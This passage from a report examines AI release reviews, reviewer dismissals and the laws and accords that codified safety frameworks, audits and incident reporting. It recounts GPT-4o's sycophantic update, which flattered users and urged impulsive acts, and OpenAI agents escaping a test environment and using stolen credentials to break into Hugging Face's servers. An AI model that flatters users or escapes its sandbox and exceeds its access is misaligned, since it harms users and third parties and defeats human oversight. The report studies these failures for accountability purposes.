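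Another allegation of skipped review came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. She said that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass a safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her account carries more weight than Kokotajlo's second-hand report because she took part in the conversation and faced penalties for lying. But she runs a competing company, and her testimony does not settle what happened in India.

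### Testers' doubts and happy users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

Part of the cause was training, in which several signals score the model's answers and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

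The combined model then went through several kinds of check:

- Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly dealt with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- In an A/B test, a small share of users got the new version so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with other people's. They seemed to like it.
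- Experienced staff chatted with the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy.

No release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. It chose to launch, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

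A larger A/B test would not have helped, because users liked the behaviour that made the model risky. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem, mentions 500 million weekly users. If the update led one in 100,000 of them to a harmful decision, that would be 5,000 people.

OpenAI staff could see the problem by Sunday 27 April, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised that problems with deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

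The programmer Simon Willison had criticised the first statement as thin, but Willison (2025) welcomed the longer one and compared it to a good engineering report after an outage. Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI, but a company has little reason to invent a story in which it overruled its own testers. There is also some evidence that OpenAI kept its promise. Before the update, it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, but about 17 months after it, deception was among the reported reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

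### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

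Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to share the new version. Later that month it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to avoid discussing self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with them.

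If the passages were mistakes, several departments signed the document without catching them. That could easily happen with 200 pages, especially if lawyers read for legal risk and engineers for whether contractors could apply the rules. The approvers may instead have read the passages and thought them acceptable, perhaps because the document prohibited something more extreme, describing young children as sexually desirable. Horwitz's report does not establish which happened. More careful reading would fix an oversight, but it would do little if the approvers had got used to the wrong standard.

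### Microsoft's services and the Israeli military

Customers can misuse a product long after its release review and hide what they do with it. In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests, Microsoft said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence to date that its cloud and AI services had been used to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

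On 6 August the *Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language outlet *Local Call*, reported that the Israeli intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a second inquiry, with the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including on the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft switched off some of a military unit's storage and AI services, citing its rule against technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

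Smith said the inquiry had not looked at the customer's data, because Microsoft's privacy commitments forbid it. The staff and lawyers used the company's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal messages. Smith credited the *Guardian* with information from outside sources that Microsoft could not have got itself. Most customers would object if a cloud company read their files to check for misuse. But some of the useful evidence was inside Microsoft, where an earlier inquiry could in principle have found it.

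The case is also hard to handle in a review of AI. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses process covers systems that could restrict human rights, but ordinary storage is not an AI system, even though it can hold the recordings that an AI system later searches. A reviewer who looks only at the AI system may therefore miss how it works together with the storage.

### What happened to the reviewers

Companies have also lost, dismissed or moved the people who do this work, and the companies and those people often disagree about why. Two of the best-known cases are those of Timnit Gebru, lead author on the paper that proposed datasheets, and Margaret Mitchell, lead author on the paper that proposed model cards. They led Google's ethical AI team together until Gebru left in December 2020. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni became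 public in early October 2026.

| Who left | The company's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru | She set conditions for staying and said she would otherwise leave, so Google accepted her resignation | She had offered to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and Google fired her by email |
| Mitchell | She broke the code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company | She had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal |
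| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | They broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | Work with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, and OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety |

Gebru's dispute with Google began with a paper on the risks of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said the paper went to internal review a day before its deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and ignored relevant research. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice and that reviewers normally looked for confidential information, not gaps in the literature. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for how her departure had made some employees doubt their place at the company, but did not say that Google had fired her. If her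 colleagues were right, managers held a critical paper to a rule they often waived for others, which would be hard to detect from the written rule alone.

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to Chan's (2026) Associated Press story, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak, one of the three, said OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He said that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, and the three researchers said in a letter that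 he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October, a week before the company's public statement, which did not specify what the three had shared. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a disagreement over how staff may work with outside evaluators, which seems right. Both sides could be partly correct, because someone allowed to talk to an evaluator can still send a document they should have withheld. An independent person with access to the messages could probably settle this without publishing them.

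The dismissals may affect other employees, whoever is right. Chan reports that the three feared the company's communications about them had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. Colleagues who do not know which message the company objected to have a reason to tell evaluators less. The news broke only days after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a company that stops a product on safety grounds can still alarm its safety staff.

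Team closures are harder to interpret than dismissals. In March 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter *Platformer* that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it still had its Office of Responsible AI and had increased the number of people doing such work over the previous six years. The two accounts are compatible, but the office wrote the rules that the team had helped people follow.

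According to the same report, the team had warned that Bing Image Creator could copy the styles of living artists and take work away from them. Employees said Microsoft released the tool in test countries without the safeguards its researchers had proposed, such as blocking artists' names. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the concerns.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as *The Information* first reported. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that these people would continue to support the work across the company. The move could have involved specialists earlier in development, or left them reporting to managers who want to launch. To tell which happened, we would need to know whether anyone outside the product teams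 could still object to a release. Meta's chief ethicist was among those who approved its chatbot rules, but that approval doesn't show whether anyone could.

### Why public cases mislead about frequency

A product that harms people may lead to complaints, lawsuits and news stories, but when a reviewer persuades a team to drop a bad feature, there is usually nothing for a journalist to report. Public cases therefore overrepresent failures by an unknown amount.

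Two companies could look identical in the press even if one catches 91% of serious problems in review and the other catches 9%. Suppose the first company's reviewers catch 100 serious problems in a year and miss ten, and five of the misses and one of the catches become public. The second company's reviewers catch only ten and miss 100, but again only five misses and one catch become public, perhaps because most of the people harmed never find out, like the rejected job applicants in the recruitment example.

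Some companies also attract more attention than others. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, well-known former employees and a lawsuit that put its executives under oath. A small supplier of hiring software has none of these, so a lack of scandals is little evidence that its reviews work. Secrecy agreements distort the record further. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, according to the NZ Herald. Kokotajlo refused, risking about $1.7 million. OpenAI said it had never taken back such shares and would drop the clause, but colleagues who signed may have kept similar stories to themselves.

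A public case can show how a particular failure happened, but public cases are not a fair sample, even when combined with the successes that companies pick for their annual reports.

### Recurring causes and possible controls

In several of these cases, an important step did not look like a full launch. The Indian trial was a test, and OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the update to be subtle. A company could treat any version that reaches outside users as a release and set up its software to block their access to a model until an approval is recorded. For the Indian trial, this would have worked only if Microsoft could not switch off the control by itself. Microsoft (2023) writes in its guide to the new Bing that it had worked with GPT-4 for months before the model's public release, so it evidently had its own access. A joint safety board would need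 control over that access to stop either partner.

Another common problem is that the evidence for launching comes as numbers and the evidence against it as someone's impression. OpenAI could have tested its testers' concern in a day or two by giving the old and new versions a few hundred messages from users with obviously bad plans and counting how often each version encouraged the plans. A company could require such a test whenever an experienced tester objects, and have anyone who overrules the objection sign a written reason. The signature would make it harder to dismiss an objection just because it lacked a number, though it would not guarantee a better decision.

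Outsiders noticed some of the problems before the companies acted. The complaint from India came about three months before Bing's public launch, and in the Meta and Israeli cases journalists prompted the changes. Companies could send complaints directly to the people who approve the next stage of a release, and require a pause when a serious complaint remains unexplained. At Microsoft's or OpenAI's scale, most complaints will be trivial or wrong, so someone would have to sort them, and a tired employee might well have dismissed a message about a rude chatbot.

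Meta's rules needed a different control, because people had already read and approved them. Child-safety specialists and parents from outside the company could have spotted the problem in minutes, since the worst examples were in plain English. When selling to armies and intelligence agencies, a company can ask about the purpose before signing and look for warning signs in its own billing records and correspondence. But a customer can lie about the purpose, and the company cannot tell from even a suspicious bill what is in a recording.

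Staff who work with outside evaluators need to know in advance what they may share. A written list of permitted material and a named person who can quickly approve exceptions would have made the dispute at OpenAI easier to resolve and might have prevented it. The law may protect some disclosures to authorities, but much of this work is routine conversation with evaluators, in which an employee has only a few minutes to decide whether to attach a file.

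## Legal texts: how company practices became standards and law

Nearly all the practices described so far began as voluntary, so a company that skipped its own release review usually broke only its own rules. Governments and standards bodies have since written several of these practices into laws and standards. Most of the new laws are management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan and run their own risk controls instead of prescribing particular technical measures. For example, a law may require a developer to test for dangerous abilities and publish its method, but let the developer choose the tests.

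Lawmakers in California and New York openly took a practice of the leading AI companies, creating and publishing safety frameworks, and required other large developers to adopt it. California's 2025 law on advanced models, SB 53 (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), begins with a finding that the major developers "have already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication" of safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them report enough. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final version of the RAISE Act, repeats the finding almost word for word.

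The table shows where each practice ended up. All the fines are maximums.

| Practice | Instrument | Duty | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programme as a whole | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | None (voluntary guidance) | Nobody | None |
| Impact assessment | ISO/IEC 42001, with guidance in ISO/IEC 42005 | Assess a system's effects on people and society | A certification body, if the company wants a certificate | Loss of the certificate |
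| Release review | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage risks throughout the system's life and run a quality system | Usually the provider itself, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Red teaming | EU AI Act, the most capable general models | Run adversarial tests and reduce severe risks | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
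| Model and system cards | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Publish a transparency report by the day of release | State authorities | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
| Frontier safety framework | The same three state laws | Publish a framework and follow it | State authorities | As for model and system cards |
| External audit | Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Hire an independent auditor every year | The auditor, then the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
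| Internal controls and board oversight | White House Accord | Set up controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | The company's own auditor and board | None |
| Public reporting | G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Answer a questionnaire (voluntary) | Nobody | None |

### Standards and what a certificate covers

The American standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, on instructions from Congress. It groups the work into four functions, which the recruitment feature from the first section can illustrate:

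- Govern: the company decides who answers for the feature and who may hold back its launch.
- Map: the team works out what the feature is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: testers submit paired applications and count how often the summary changes with the applicant's name.
- Manage: someone decides which problems to fix first, whether to launch, and what to watch afterwards.

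The NIST framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Two companies could follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same feature, so a company that says it "aligns with NIST" has described its method but not how much risk it accepts.

The vocabulary has spread. In its Hiroshima report, Microsoft describes its programme as one to "map, measure, and manage risks", using red teaming to map risks and systematic testing to measure them. Microsoft's first Responsible AI Standard dates from 2019, so company practices and outside standards probably influenced each other.

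ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. A company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets the standard. The standard also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, explains how to do these assessments, including when to start, whom to consult and what to record. It is guidance, so companies can't be certified against it.

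A certification auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether the management system exists and works as described. For the recruitment feature, the auditor could check that the team wrote an impact assessment, that the right person approved it, and that someone followed up on the problems it listed. The auditor would not submit a thousand paired applications to see whether the feature treats women fairly. The company also chooses which part of its business the certificate covers and explains which of the standard's suggested controls it has left out, so a buyer should read the scope before relying on the certificate. On the four questions in the first section, certification is good evidence that the company did the activity, some evidence that it did it competently, and very weak evidence about harm.

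### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closest to making release review compulsory for ordinary products. It lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and access to education. Anyone who sells a system for these uses must maintain a risk-management process throughout the system's life, write technical documentation before putting it on the market, and run a quality system with written procedures and named responsibilities. They must also monitor the system in use and report serious incidents.

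The recruitment feature would probably be high-risk, because the list includes software that analyses job applications. The Act makes an exception for systems that only do a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people, and a company might argue that a summary is only preparatory. The company makes this judgement itself and records its reasons. The law therefore has the same weakness as internal triage, because a system can be put in the wrong category without anyone noticing. Most providers of clearly high-risk systems also assess their own compliance. Only a few kinds, such as some biometric systems, need approval from an outside body.

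The dates for these duties have been hard to plan around. Under the 2024 text, the duties would apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the products, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

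General-purpose models have separate rules, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also carry out adversarial testing, take measures against severe risks, report incidents and maintain good security. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to impose fines. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

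The Act describes these duties briefly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail. Developers can sign the Code to show how they comply, or find another way. Its safety chapter contains the loop of assessment and repair described in the first section. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, with fields for size, architecture, computing power, energy use and the origins of the training data. These are roughly the facts that the Foundation Model Transparency Index found companies withholding. The form specifies who may see each field, and most of the answers go to the AI Office on request or to companies that build on the model. European rules therefore make companies record much of what they had stopped disclosing, but don't require them to publish it.

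The Code may also influence rules outside the EU. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let some developers meet one of the bill's duties by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU Act's article on codes of practice.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023, under a programme named after the Hiroshima summit. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a public questionnaire on how companies apply the code. It has since piloted version 2.0 of the questionnaire, and OpenAI submitted the account of its GPT-4o red teaming for that version. The framework is open to companies that develop or deploy advanced AI.

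The answers vary greatly in depth. Microsoft explains in some detail how it divides red teaming between its central team and its product teams, but answers only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. No outside body audits the answers, so the questionnaire mainly helps readers compare what companies are willing to say about the same subjects. Microsoft says there is "significant overlap" between the frameworks it reports under, which makes another report easier to write but also less likely to contain anything new.

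### California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill in 2024 and asked experts for advice. Their report led to a less ambitious bill, SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European figure. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a frontier safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the decision to release, the use of outside assessors, security, and risks from models used only inside the company. They must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with the reason for it, within 30 days. Stelling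 and colleagues found that xAI had softened several commitments without a clear justification, which SB 53 now prohibits covered developers from doing.

The law also makes a company's promises binding, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. But it sets few requirements for what those promises should be. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Careful wording may therefore protect a developer better than careful testing. For example, a developer could set its threshold for biological weapons far too high, explain this clearly, and still comply.

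New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version used training cost as one test of which models it covered. Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The two states' requirements for frameworks are nearly identical. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* calls them identical, but California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires one "in detail" of how it "handles" them. A lawyer for the state could argue that New York's wording demands more.

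New York also gives the work to a new office in its financial regulator. The office can write further rules and charges large developers for its costs. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. In both states the limit is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. It covers theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, there were no reports of anyone being hurt, so whether the law required a report would probably depend on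 the deception clause, which is very open to interpretation. An earlier draft of SB 53 defined some incidents more broadly, and lawmakers narrowed them to cases that cause harm. That spares the state trivial reports, but it also excludes reports of near misses, which are among the most useful in aviation.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives the votes as 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Much of the text matches the other two states' laws. The first duties, including the registration of large developers, start on 1 January 2027, and the requirements to publish a framework and undergo independent audits start a year later. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

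Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit must work:

1. The developer hires an auditor with experience of frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents that the developer published with parts removed.
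3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important departures and assesses the internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The third step addresses a gap, since only one of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored described a senior risk executive in detail. A company without such an executive would find the absence awkward to explain to an auditor whose report becomes public.

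The audit still has limits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering compliance with the Act's obligations, but the Act's text refers only to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. The auditor also has no duty to test a model, and could find that a developer had followed its framework perfectly without assessing whether the framework's thresholds were sensible.

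Confidentiality could weaken the audit too. A developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, which makes it harder to check a complicated claim later. The developer also decides what to redact from the published report, on permitted grounds such as trade secrets and security, and must explain the redactions as far as those grounds allow. Even the attorney general is entitled only to the report "with redactions". An official who suspects that a company has hidden an embarrassing finding may have to start a legal dispute to see it.

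A large developer that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company covered by the duty, and far less for the biggest. Under the EU Act, a 3% fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million. For a large developer, the published report is probably a stronger incentive than the American fine, because customers and investors will read it.

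### Protection for people who speak up

SB 53 also protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, who do a good deal of companies' red teaming, but the final law does not.

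Illinois has similar rules. The California committee's analysis lists both an anonymous channel and monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents these as going beyond California's rules. The more important change is probably to Illinois's general whistleblower law, which now forbids retaliation for good-faith reports of violations of the new Act. This could help employees outside safety teams. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions.

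These laws would not clearly have protected Korbak in his dispute with OpenAI, because METR is neither a public authority nor a colleague. They protect someone who tells the state about a danger, but leave companies free to decide how their staff talk to outside evaluators in ordinary work. They also do little for an engineer who thinks a hiring tool discriminates, because that is not a catastrophic risk. Discrimination and employment laws may protect that engineer.

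### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later statements. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the leaders agreed on the accord, but neither company signed it.

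The Accord has four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved. This structure resembles the three lines of defence, with an outside auditor added. It would be a considerable change for some signatories, since OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks both scored zero for internal audit in 2025.

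The September text gave no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on five dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

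By 31 January 2027, each is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

Companies can meet most of these deadlines on paper. Hiring an auditor takes only a signed contract, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies commit to having the minimum standards but only "will aim" to hold the board meeting. If a committee meets in January, its auditor may have been at work for less than a month, and the standards it is supposed to review may be a few days old. The first meeting could still be useful if directors ask what the auditor will be allowed to see.

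Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that the administration announced no way of enforcing it. The signatories accept in the text that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Until then, a company that hires a friendly auditor or misses a deadline will face criticism but no fine. The Accord also doesn't replace the Illinois audit. Illinois can accept a federal substitute only if it is a law, regulation or guidance document with audit requirements at least as strict as the state's.

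### Who held the pen

Companies helped write most of these texts, in different ways. The Accord was written by the companies it binds. Stan summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea for it after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and sent round a draft before the lunch. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support, and two of Politico's sources said he and administration officials also helped shape the text. Zuckerberg described the Accord as "a start" that the whole industry could agree to.

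In Europe, independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, but nearly 1,000 participants commented on the drafts, and model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but did not join the Accord. Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and a year later its chief executive drafted the American text. The two documents share some provisions, including named responsibilities and outside checks, but the European one is tied to a law with fines. Meta's choices are at least consistent with a preference for unenforceable commitments, though it may also have had specific objections to the Code.

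California offers the best evidence of what industry pressure removed, because the committee's analysis lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and made assessments of internally used models confidential. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, three others wanted more changes, and Anthropic supported it. Some of the changes were sensible, since a small developer would struggle with the full set of duties. But lawmakers kept most of what companies already did voluntarily and removed the main outside check, the independent audits. Illinois passed an audit requirement the following year with no votes against it in the House, which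 suggests that it was politically possible.

Companies are also trying to shape a federal law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that many of the building blocks already exist, citing developers' voluntary commitments and their work with CAISI, the government's testing centre. Building on existing practices is usually easier than inventing new ones, but it favours the companies that already use them. In August 2026 the White House agreed on an earlier voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, but did not publish it. Smaller developers, who could hardly prepare for rules they had not seen, were unhappy, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

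NIST and the standards bodies consult more openly, but large companies can afford to send experts to far more meetings than a charity that represents job applicants can. Microsoft reports "significant contributions" to standards and best practices. Company expertise is valuable because a standard written without engineers may be impossible to follow. The companies' involvement may also explain why so many of the texts describe a process that a large company already has.

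### From model card to transparency report

The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed shows what a practice can gain and lose on its way into law.

The transparency report is the legal successor to the model card in California, New York and Illinois. Every developer of a frontier model must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. A company can meet these requirements by including all this information in a model card or system card.

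Developers must publish the report before or at the same time as the model. Google broke no law when it published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late in 2025, but a large developer that did the same with a covered model today could be fined. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that removes information from the report must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. In Illinois, the summaries must also be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare developers.

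But the laws do not require most of what Mitchell and colleagues thought a model card should tell users. Developers do not have to report error rates for women over 50, or for any other group, or describe the training data, the test data, the measures they used or the model's ordinary limitations. A developer below the revenue threshold could fit the whole report on half a page. California and Illinois encourage companies to publish more, and the largest ones already do, but a company that wants to publish less can now point to the legal minimum. The recruitment feature would need no report of its own, because the laws apply to the large model underneath it and not to products built on that model.

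EU law requires more of the original model card's information for high-risk products, but fewer people get to see it. If the recruitment feature counts as high-risk, its technical file must state how accurate it is for the groups it will be used on, and the instructions for employers must include such figures where appropriate. The authorities can ask for the file. Employers must tell applicants that they use the feature, but don't have to tell them how often it makes mistakes about people like them.

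## Records of compliance: what happens when self-review is required

Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to plan and run their own risk controls but let them decide most of the details. Governments tried this in food, chemicals and banking long before AI, and more recently with hiring software and online platforms, so there are records to learn from.

Two theories predict what those records should show. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue that management-based regulation can work if the regulator can see and judge what firms do. The American sociologist of law Lauren Edelman was more sceptical, arguing that firms answer vague laws with offices, policies and procedures that look like compliance, and that courts and regulators gradually accept these as compliance.

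### When it makes sense to let firms plan

A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a filter on a chimney, which works when firms are alike and their methods change slowly. It can also set a result, such as a maximum level of pollution, which works when it can measure that result cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation for cases where firms differ and the harm is hard to measure. Under this approach, the regulator requires each firm to study its own risks and write a plan, and usually requires the firm to follow it.

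Most AI fits this description. The recruitment feature from the first section and a model that can find security flaws need different safeguards, and both may change within months. But some harms, such as differences in error rates between men and women, can be measured, so a regulator could set limits for those and require companies to plan for the rest. American meat regulators similarly combined compulsory safety plans with limits on salmonella.

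Coglianese and Lazer also show why a firm may prefer not to look for problems. Suppose a thorough bias test of the recruitment feature costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to the company. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will run the test even if no law requires it. Now suppose the test also has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that hurts only applicants, and that a regulator would then force the company to spend $2 million on repairs. The company now expects to lose $150,000 by testing, including the cost of the test, so it will test only if the expected penalty for not testing is higher than that.

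When firms have little reason of their own to carry out a costly plan, the regulator needs to be able to evaluate three things:

- the data behind the plan, independently of the firm
- whether the plan makes sense given those data
- whether the firm follows the plan

American food regulators struggled with all three. From the 1990s, food processors had to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each and keep records. The Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year, and usually looked at one product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply.

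The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans. An AI regulator could have the same problem if it hired plenty of inspectors but few who understood how to test a model.

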